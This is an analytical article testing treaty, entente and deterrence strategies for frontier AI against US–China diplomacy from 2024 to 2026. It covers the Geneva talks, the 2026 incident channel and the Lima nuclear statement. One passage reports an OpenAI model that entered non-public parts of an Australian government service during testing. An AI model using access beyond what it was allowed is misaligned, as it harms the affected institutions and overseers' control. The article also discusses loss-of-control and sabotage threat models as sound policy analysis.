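# US–China relations on AI from 2024 to 2026 as a test of treaty, entente and deterrence strategies

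## What do the treaty, entente and deterrence strategies assume about the United States and China?

American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build nearly all of the world's frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The US and Chinese governments both have nuclear weapons, and they disagree over trade and Taiwan. Anyone who plans for AI much more powerful than today's has to make assumptions about how these two governments will behave.

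Since 2024, researchers, company heads and former officials have proposed three main kinds of strategy. In a treaty strategy, the United States and China agree to limit or halt the most dangerous AI development and check each other's compliance. In an entente strategy, a coalition of democracies gains and keeps a lead in AI, then uses it to set terms for others. In a deterrence strategy, each country holds back because it expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance. Another option, close to what governments have mostly done, is to leave AI companies largely alone. Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that they had seen no credible account of how this approach could stay stable once AI becomes important to armies and economies.

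Each strategy can work only if certain premises are true. Most of these premises concern what the US and Chinese governments believe, can do and will tolerate, so the record of 2024 to 2026 is evidence for or against them.

### Why these two countries matter most

Some of the strategies' assumptions concern money. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put private AI investment in the United States at nearly $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the $12.4 billion reported for China. The Chinese figure excludes much state-directed investment, so the true gap is smaller. Five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and no group of mid-sized countries could come close to that amount.

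China is much closer to the frontier than its private investment would suggest. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They guess that if both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would need a couple of years. These estimates are rough, but they explain why plans center on the United States and China rather than on one country or many.

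Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, comes mostly from specialized chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best of these chips, and factories in Taiwan make a large share of them. China claims Taiwan as its own territory. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war between nuclear powers.

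### A weapon, and something that could escape

Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match capable humans across cognitive tasks and might arrive only shortly before superintelligence. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence", or SI, as a name for AI in general, but the three strategies concern superintelligence in the narrower sense.

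One reason people fear superintelligence is what its owner could do with it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, describes two degrees of military advantage. In the first, a country gains a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a rival's power grid and other infrastructure, but the rival's nuclear weapons still protect it from conquest. In the second, AI finds the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or makes a missile shield that works, and the rival's nuclear weapons no longer protect it. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts the second possibility because countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Rendall and colleagues reply that a government that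 merely worried about a disarming strike might still be quick to use its nuclear weapons in a crisis.

The other fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about this happening through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI does all AI research and development and each generation builds the next. Suppose one AI did world-class research at 100 times human pace, and its owner ran 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and nobody could safely rehearse the later stages. AI already does a good part of the work, though a recursion would begin only once people were no longer involved. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products.

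Hendrycks and colleagues call loss of control the default result of letting AI recursively improve itself at full speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts it as a real risk but rejects the idea that theory alone shows it to be inevitable or even probable. This disagreement explains much of why people favor different strategies. Someone who mainly fears that AI will escape control has reason to want everyone to stop, while someone who mainly fears that the wrong government will control it has reason to want the right one to get it first. Either fear can also lead someone to support deterrence.

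### The treaty strategy

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty in which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the advance of general AI, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI. The two governments would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips, ban research that leads toward superintelligence, and verify compliance themselves. The halt would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving the safety problems.

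For a treaty to work, both governments have to believe that their own AI could be dangerous. A leader who thinks that only the other country's AI might get out of control will welcome that country's restraint and keep building. Scher and colleagues concede that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, but they hope that leaders who came to understand the risk would change their minds. They add that a halt would also help against terrorism, mass unemployment and war, so a leader could want one without believing that AI might escape control. Hendrycks and colleagues are unpersuaded, because militaries want the same hazardous capabilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger a pause.

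The two governments must also be able to bargain over AI while they quarrel about tariffs, export controls (rules that forbid or license the sale of goods or technology abroad) and Taiwan. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the difficulty as a game between two countries, each of which either races or holds back. Score the outcomes for one of them, where only the order of the scores matters:

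| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **As advocates of racing see it** | | |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| **As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it** | | |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

On the upper scores, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these scores overstate the benefits of racing, because a race raises the chance of war and of losing control, and the winner may not end up dominating anybody. On their lower scores, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

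But if its rival races, a country still does better by racing too, because it gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0. So even with payoffs chosen by opponents of racing, holding back makes sense only for a country that is confident its rival is holding back too. The two sides would also give up different things, which complicates the bargain. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its technological lead under their agreement.

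Since neither side trusts the other, that confidence has to come from checking. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a pause without verification would be toothless, because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. The treaty strategy therefore assumes that checking is possible. Scher and colleagues think it is, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain. This assumption may also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that went on for three years, a developer could do the same job with about a twenty-seventh of the computation, and inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters of chips. This is why the draft restricts research as well as hardware.

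### The entente strategy

The best-known statement of the entente strategy is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), which proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its own supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment that makes them. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and would share AI's benefits with every country that supported it. More and more of the world would join, until even the worst adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing. Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* reports that the RAND Corporation also uses the word "entente" and that others privately call the idea "hegemony" or "crush China". Tegmark considers it bad for American security. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a gentler, related proposal, Cullen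 O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which member states regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and together withhold essential inputs from countries outside the arrangement.

The entente strategy needs the United States to have a lead that lasts through the period when AI becomes decisive and gives it power that a rival can't match. A lead on a test of coding skill is not enough. Amodei argues that such a lead is possible because China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, the critical period very likely falls within those years, and the leader may pull away once AI builds better AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that pulling away would give any government an advantage. They argue that the faster AI improves itself, the more likely it is that no government stays in control of it.

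The entente strategy needs the coalition to keep chips and secrets from China. Amodei calls refusing to sell chips and chip-making tools perhaps the most important single action available. Secrets are harder to protect than hardware. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation, and gain some of its abilities without breaking into any systems. If either route works well, the rival can follow the coalition's advances while spending less than the coalition did to develop them.

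The entente strategy also needs allies to act together, because the United States doesn't make the most advanced chips by itself, and a ban that one supplier ignores mostly shifts sales to that supplier. Amodei wrote that the plan would be very difficult, would require close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, and would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to use threats and when to offer incentives.

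Finally, even a large lead helps only if the United States uses it to make AI safer or to bring China to terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays made a similar case, wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume both that China would not start a preventive war while the United States pulled ahead and that the United States would care about safety once it had the lead. On the second point, they note that the Trump administration announced that it would pursue global AI dominance and showed little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

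### The deterrence strategy

Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would disable the project with a "maiming attack", ranging from covert tampering with a training run to, as a last resort, a missile strike on a data center. Because every government could expect this, none would make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a description of current relations between the AI powers as well as a recommendation. The description can be checked against current events, which makes MAIM easier to test than a treaty that nobody has signed and that might still work later.

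Deterrence assumes that each government expects a rival's superintelligence to threaten its survival. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such a system would endanger everyone if the rival lost control of it, and everyone else if the rival kept control. This is a sound reason for governments to fear a rival's superintelligence, but they may not actually fear it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it, and a government that does so has no reason to attack a rival over it.

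Deterrence also assumes that each government can see the rival's progress and sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider both fairly easy at present, because frontier AI depends on a few enormous data centers and the companies that run them are easy to spy on. Barnett and Scher point out that security at the leading projects must then be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough for a rival state to spy on the projects and sabotage them. It is not obvious that such a level of security exists, or that a company under attack would keep its security there.

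Deterrence also assumes that both sides understand the threats and that the racing side will back down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that decision-makers "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". A government that hasn't heard the threat, or doesn't believe it, will keep going until it is surprised by an attack. The threat might not be believable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a visible intelligence explosion might produce the same resolve.

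The assumptions of deterrence are hard to reconcile with those of entente. If China can see an American bid for dominance coming and disable it, the coalition never gets to use its lead. Hendrycks and colleagues make this objection to a government-run "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, arguing that satellites could easily observe it and that China "would not sit idle" while it was built. Deterrence is more compatible with treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an American company builds an AI able to do almost all remote work, China threatens war if development continues, and the two governments agree to let China verify that American progress stays slow. Because threats can lead to agreements in this way, evidence that threats work is not necessarily evidence against treaties.

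### How an event bears on a premise

Almost any event looks like confirmation to somebody. To judge what it is worth, ask how likely the event was if the premise is true, and how likely it was if the premise is false. The ratio of those two numbers gives the strength of the evidence, and a standard result in probability, Bayes' rule, gives the arithmetic:

odds after the event = odds before the event × (chance of the event if the premise is true ÷ chance of the event if it is false)

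The US government has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, a decision that later sections cover in detail. It is evidence against the entente premise that the coalition can keep chips from China, and how strong that evidence is depends on how likely the approval would have been if the premise were true or false. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a government able and willing to keep chips from China would still have approved such a sale with a probability of 0.5, perhaps as a concession in a trade deal, and that a government unable to do so would have approved it with a probability of 0.8. For someone who starts undecided, the odds in favor of the premise fall from 1 to 1 to about 0.63 to 1 (0.5 divided by 0.8), which lowers confidence in it from 50% to about 38%.

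The sale made headlines, but it shifts the odds only modestly because it was fairly likely whether or not the premise was true. Someone who began with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the premise (80%) would move to 2.5 to 1 (71%) and still consider it likely. People who disagree about what the H200 sale shows may agree on every fact and differ only on the 0.5 estimate. Rendall and colleagues cite the sale as a sign that the US government has not consistently been racing, which is a separate claim and needs its own pair of estimates.

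AI companies in both countries have spent heavily on computing since 2024, but this spending, however large, does not favor any of the three accounts, because supporters of all three expected it. Supporters of a treaty think nothing stops a race without one, and supporters of entente plan to scale up quickly. Supporters of deterrence also expected the spending, since Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to compete hard in AI while deterring bids for dominance. If the spending had a probability of 0.95 under each account, comparing any two accounts would multiply the odds by 0.95/0.95, or 1, leaving them unchanged. A small event that one account made likely and another made unlikely, such as a single Chinese data center opening to American inspectors, would be much stronger evidence.

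The lack of public reports of sabotage is very weak evidence that it isn't happening, even on a large scale, because a successful covert attack on a training run would probably stay secret.

A second approval of chip sales, with the same illustrative numbers, would lower the odds from 0.63:1 to about 0.39:1, but only if it were new evidence. If one president's trade policy explains both approvals, the second was likely after the first whether or not the premise is true, so it should count for little. If a strategy needs four premises to be true, and each independently has a 70% chance, the chance that all four are true is only about 24%. With three such premises it is about 34%, but that doesn't make a three-premise strategy sounder than a four-premise one, because the count depends on how one splits or merges premises. A strategy can fail because events have made a single premise much less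 likely, even if they haven't affected the others.

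## Why did official US–China talks on AI stop after Geneva, and what restarted them?

The treaty strategy assumes that the United States and China can bargain over AI while they quarrel over tariffs, chips and Taiwan. Officials from the two countries held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but did not hold a second round for 28 months. In September 2026, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. How much the lapse weakens the treaty strategy's assumption, and how much the restart supports it, depends on why each happened.

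### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the talks when they met in California in November 2023. Their delegations met for one day, on May 14, 2024, and announced neither an agreement nor a date for another meeting.

Washington wanted to discuss risk, including how China might misuse AI, while Beijing wanted to discuss American restrictions, above all the export controls that had kept the best AI chips out of China since October 2022. Neither side had come to settle the issue the other raised, and American officials had said beforehand that the export controls were not up for negotiation.

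The delegations were also mismatched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the United States sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. The American experts seem to have found no counterparts who tested models and could compare methods with them, and the Chinese diplomats seem to have found no one who could change the export controls they objected to.

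The meeting left most of the basic questions open. Brookings still lists several as problems for the new dialogue: who should take part, how to treat open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), whether China should have access to American models, and how the talks relate to chip controls.

### Why no second round followed

The change of administration in Washington came too late to explain why the talks stopped. Biden had eight months left in office after Geneva, and no second round took place in that time. The approaching election may have mattered, since Chinese officials had little reason to invest in talks with people who might be gone by January. Yet Beijing was still willing to agree to language on AI with an outgoing president. In November 2024, after Donald Trump's election, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed on a statement about human control of nuclear weapons. Neither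 government, however, kept up regular work between officials.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that distrust and rivalry are the fundamental obstacles, but that fragmented bureaucracies explain why talks fail even when leaders want them. American agencies change leadership with each new administration, and without people who can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize the next step, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". This explanation fits 2025 well, when a new American team had to start from nothing, but fits the second half of 2024 less well, because the officials who went to Geneva were still in their jobs.

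The mismatched delegations made the first meeting less useful, but the mismatch seems more like a result of the two governments' different aims than a reason the talks stopped. Either government could easily have fixed it if it had wanted a second round.

China's objection to the chip controls explains the early months better. If Beijing saw talks about risk as something Washington wanted, it could withhold them until Washington gave something on chips, and the Biden administration was tightening the controls. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and the events of 2026 show that the link was not fixed. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the restart, notes that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had ruled chip controls off the agenda for September 2026. On September 8, American agencies had also accused six Chinese AI companies of using distillation to copy American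 models' abilities. China came to the talks anyway. But the Trump administration had by then approved some sales of Nvidia chips to China, so Beijing may have dropped its condition because Washington had partly met it. The public record doesn't show whether that was the reason.

The trade war began in early 2025, so it cannot explain the lack of AI talks in 2024. It is a good explanation for 2025, when the two countries briefly put tariffs of more than 100% on each other's goods. To end the trade war, the governments set up a negotiating channel. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win*, a fact sheet from May 2025, named Vice Premier He Lifeng to run it for China, and Greer and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for the United States. Sixteen months later, the same three people held the talks that restarted the AI dialogue, an effect of the trade war that nobody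 seems to have planned.

The lapse probably had different causes at different times. Disagreement over chips and the purpose of the talks can explain it in 2024, and a new US administration and a trade war can explain it in 2025. None of these causes required either government to reject AI talks in principle.

### Unofficial talks in the meantime

Talks between private citizens of the two countries ("track two") continued during the gap, as did meetings that mixed private citizens with officials ("track 1.5"). At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice in September 2024, leading scientists from China and the West called on governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. At the Dialogues' Shanghai meeting in July 2025, they called for red lines that outsiders could verify were being respected.

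A more political track 1.5 dialogue has run since 2023. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese agencies and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, in Beijing on August 25, 2026, for the dialogue's third meeting. This was less than four weeks before the official talks, and AI was on the agenda.

Such meetings can keep specialists in contact and test wording that officials may later use, but they can't commit anyone to anything. There is no public evidence that a track-two proposal led to the official restart, though an incident channel is similar in purpose to what the scientists asked for in Venice.

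### The restart

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI, which Asia Society counts among the summit's most important results. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on five anonymous sources, that the first official AI talks of Trump's presidency would take place in September, with Bessent leading the American side. Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

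Relations were strained in the weeks before the meeting. Besides the accusations about distillation, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Less than two weeks later, on September 20, Bessent and Greer met He in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a short report from the state news agency Xinhua, is almost entirely about trade and mentions AI only in its closing sentence.

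*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the new talks the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, which had reached its eighth round. Diplomats and security officials had led the first official talks on AI, in Geneva, outside that mechanism. The officials leading the new talks also negotiate tariffs and soybean purchases. He Lifeng and Bessent are closer to each other in rank than the Geneva delegations were, but neither is an AI specialist, and the AI dialogue may fail if the trade truce does.

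Huxiu gives a more dramatic account of the restart. On September 18, CNN reported that during the conflict with Iran that spring, an American military analyst had used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot had wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the chatbot's report and had the operation called off. Because the talks followed on September 20 and the agreement on September 26, Huxiu infers that the near miss led to the incident channel.

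The published story can't have prompted the talks, since Reuters had reported the plan for them in July. The near miss itself might have, if American officials knew about it and privately drew the lesson, but neither government has linked the two. The presidents' meeting schedule fits the timing better. Trump and Xi had planned up to four meetings in 2026, an unprecedented number, and presidents who meet that often need things to announce. They could announce an exchange of views on AI without either of them making a concession.

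Concern about incidents probably did shape what the officials talked about. By the summer the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to disable access to two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) reports that the two sides meant the new dialogue to produce agreement on the main risks, such as runaway AI agents. Runaway agents are a form of loss of control, and having them on the agenda helps supporters of a treaty more than the meeting itself does.

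### What the two governments agreed in September

Xi was in the United States from September 23 to 25. On the last day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI. A few hours later, the White House published a fact sheet with three sentences on AI that could be read as one. The Chinese government released a list of eight results the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full Chinese list.

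| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Status** | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of SI | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
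| **Direct line** | A "communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" here is only Trump's preferred word for AI, so the two names refer to the same subject. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese government used "AI" throughout its own version of the announcement.

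The two versions are nearly the same in substance, and both are thin. The governments promised to exchange views and set up a communication line, but neither agreed to limit the size of a training run, delay a release or admit an inspector. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump was also reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing the American lead.

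CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit had brought no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The Chinese list also includes a separate agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A crisis that began with an AI system could well fall under both arrangements, which makes it more important to know who should call whom.

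### Who staffs the incident channel, and what triggers an alert?

The two governments have not made public key details of their channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what notice each side would give. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. According to Huxiu, China had also not named an official to run its side.

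Setting the threshold for an alert is the hard part. Stan reports that the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats. According to Huxiu, China wants reciprocity because it doesn't want Washington alone to decide what counts as such a threat. Huxiu also cites a British research center that recorded 306 cases of AI acting out of control in July 2026, about ten a day. The line would be useless if every such case required a call, but if only national security threats did, months might pass without one, and neither government would learn whether the other was observing the arrangement.

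One real case shows the difficulty. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Under a national security threshold, Washington would probably have had nothing to report to Beijing, because the system wasn't Chinese and nobody was hurt. Yet an American company's AI had entered a foreign government's system without permission, which sounds like the kind of event such a channel is for.

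In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. LaRoche worries that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The channel also won't help if one side refuses to answer, as China's defense ministry did in February 2023 when it declined a call from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

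Some people on the Chinese side want firmer terms than the September text contains. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* carries an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that the two sides had left the specifics for November because time was short in September. The article proposes common grades of risk, beginning with a definition of "major risk", and rules on which incidents each side must report, how soon, with what information, and what the consequences of not reporting should be. Such rules would go beyond an exchange of views because they would set obligations that a government could break.

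### November: a speech, a summit and a missing session

Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

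Exchanging testing practices would be a meaningful step for two governments with so little shared vocabulary, since inspectors cannot check a limit on dangerous abilities unless both sides measure those abilities in similar ways. But a government that explains how it tests for hacking skill, for example, also reveals what it can't detect. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests beginning with limited, non-sensitive technical information and warns that distrust could slow even that. It is also unclear whether China agreed to the plan. Bessent described what the American side expected, and the Chinese government mentioned neither testing nor human authority in its public summary.

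Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). According to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. But Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump also said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without saying what they were. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses the phrase "minimum guardrails" instead, and reports that Trump discussed superintelligence with Xi without going into what the word meant. The next day Bessent added that the leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions made with AI.

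It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. In September Bessent had said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks. By November 17, the day before the APEC summit opened, the governments had not announced a date for a separate session. A picture caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published on November 24, still described the next dialogue as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session since. Officials may have talked in Shenzhen on the margins of the summit, the two governments may count the presidents' own conversation as the promised exchange, or the session may have been delayed. In any case, the specifics that the negotiators had put off until November remain unpublished.

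### Is this bargaining, or only talk?

Supporters of a treaty can point out that the dialogue has continued despite several disputes. It began days after the accusations of distillation. People's Daily's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) recounts that in the autumn the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. BigGo Finance reports that Washington tightened its limits on chip exports just before Shenzhen. The presidents still met and discussed AI, whereas in 2024 a dispute over chips may have been enough to end the talks.

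Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that the two countries can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Their precedent is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. But China canceled those meetings in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and did not resume them until 2024. The meetings were therefore unavailable during one of the tensest periods in the agreement's history.

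Skeptics reply that the talks continue because they limit nothing. A government that intended to race would lose nothing by accepting the September text, and might gain a warning about an accident elsewhere. Game theorists call this kind of message cheap talk. An insincere sender can send it as easily as a sincere one, so it should do little to change anyone's view of the sender's intentions.

Both arguments are sound because they concern different claims. The first claim is that the two governments can negotiate about AI during other disputes. After the long lapse in talks, a reasonable person might have given this a 30% chance. As an illustration, the events of September to November might have been 90% likely if the claim is true and 30% likely if it is false. The odds would then triple from 3:7 to 9:7, raising confidence to about 56%. The second claim is that both governments would accept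 binding limits on AI, which might start at 10%. Talks like these were perhaps 90% likely if that claim is true, but they were also fairly likely, say 60%, if it is false. The odds would then rise from 1:9 to 1:6, raising confidence to only about 14%.

A treaty needs both claims to be true. The direct evidence from Washington on the second is unfavorable, since both Trump and Kratsios have publicly rejected international control. But their statements, too, commit them to little, and Trump went from reluctance about guardrails in September to endorsing joint ones in November, so the statements don't show what the United States would do if it were badly frightened.

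Talks can be useful even when neither side gives anything up, provided both want the same thing. Neither government wants to mistake a malfunctioning AI for an attack, so a truthful warning helps both, and the incident channel could prevent a war without limiting AI development. But because both sides have reason to want the channel whether or not they would accept limits, it is weak evidence that limits would follow. An act against a government's immediate interest would be stronger evidence, such as Beijing calling about a failure at a Chinese company before any newspaper reported it. Naming the officials who answer the line would be a small start. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

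## What did the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons commit each side to?

On November 16, 2024, six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and agreed on one sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. It is still the closest the two governments have come to a shared written limit on AI.

Each government published its own summary, or readout, of the meeting, and the presidents signed no joint document. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two presidents affirmed that it was necessary to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses the same wording, except with "stressed" in place of "affirmed." Both governments placed the sentence in a paragraph about AI, though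 the sentence itself doesn't mention AI.

The surrounding text differs more between the two readouts. The American readout also includes the leaders' wish to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner." The main Chinese readout omits both points, but *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which a ministry spokesperson published a few hours later, includes them. China therefore accepted the broader language, though only in a secondary document.

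### What each country had said before

The sentence committed the United States to nothing new, because the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes* reports that in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said France and Britain had made similar commitments and asked China and Russia to do the same. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* adds that in October 2024 a White House national security memo made the American rule an explicit prohibition.

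China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but that promise does not specify whether a human must make the decision to use them. According to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), China had never said that humans must control that decision before the 2024 statement. GZERO Media reports that China had resisted all nuclear arms talks for months.

In *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, Sullivan (2024), then Biden's national security adviser, called the statement the two countries' first joint statement of its kind. He described a long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and said "you need to start somewhere." He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI.

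A reporter asked what had changed since China's recent refusal to sign a text on military AI from a conference in Seoul, which also dealt with nuclear weapons. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing and said only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had a year earlier. China may have found one sentence between two presidents easier to accept than a longer document that dozens of other countries had endorsed.

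### What the sentence leaves out

The statement has no legal force. No legislature ratified it, and either government could abandon it without giving notice. Sullivan told a reporter that there was "obviously not" any assurance that Trump would carry it out.

A broader nuclear declaration shows how little such statements can restrain a government. In January 2022, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and threatened to use nuclear weapons. China kept enlarging its arsenal, which the US Defense Department expects to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, up from the low 600s in 2024. The declaration did not forbid that growth, which is partly why China could sign it.

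The Lima statement also does not define "human control." The term could mean only that a person gives the final order. It could also require that this person understand the evidence well enough to reject a bad recommendation, or that people be able to halt a launch already under way. The statement covers only "the decision to use" the weapons, so it is narrower than the policy the United States had already committed to on its own, which also covers the actions that inform the decision and those that carry it out.

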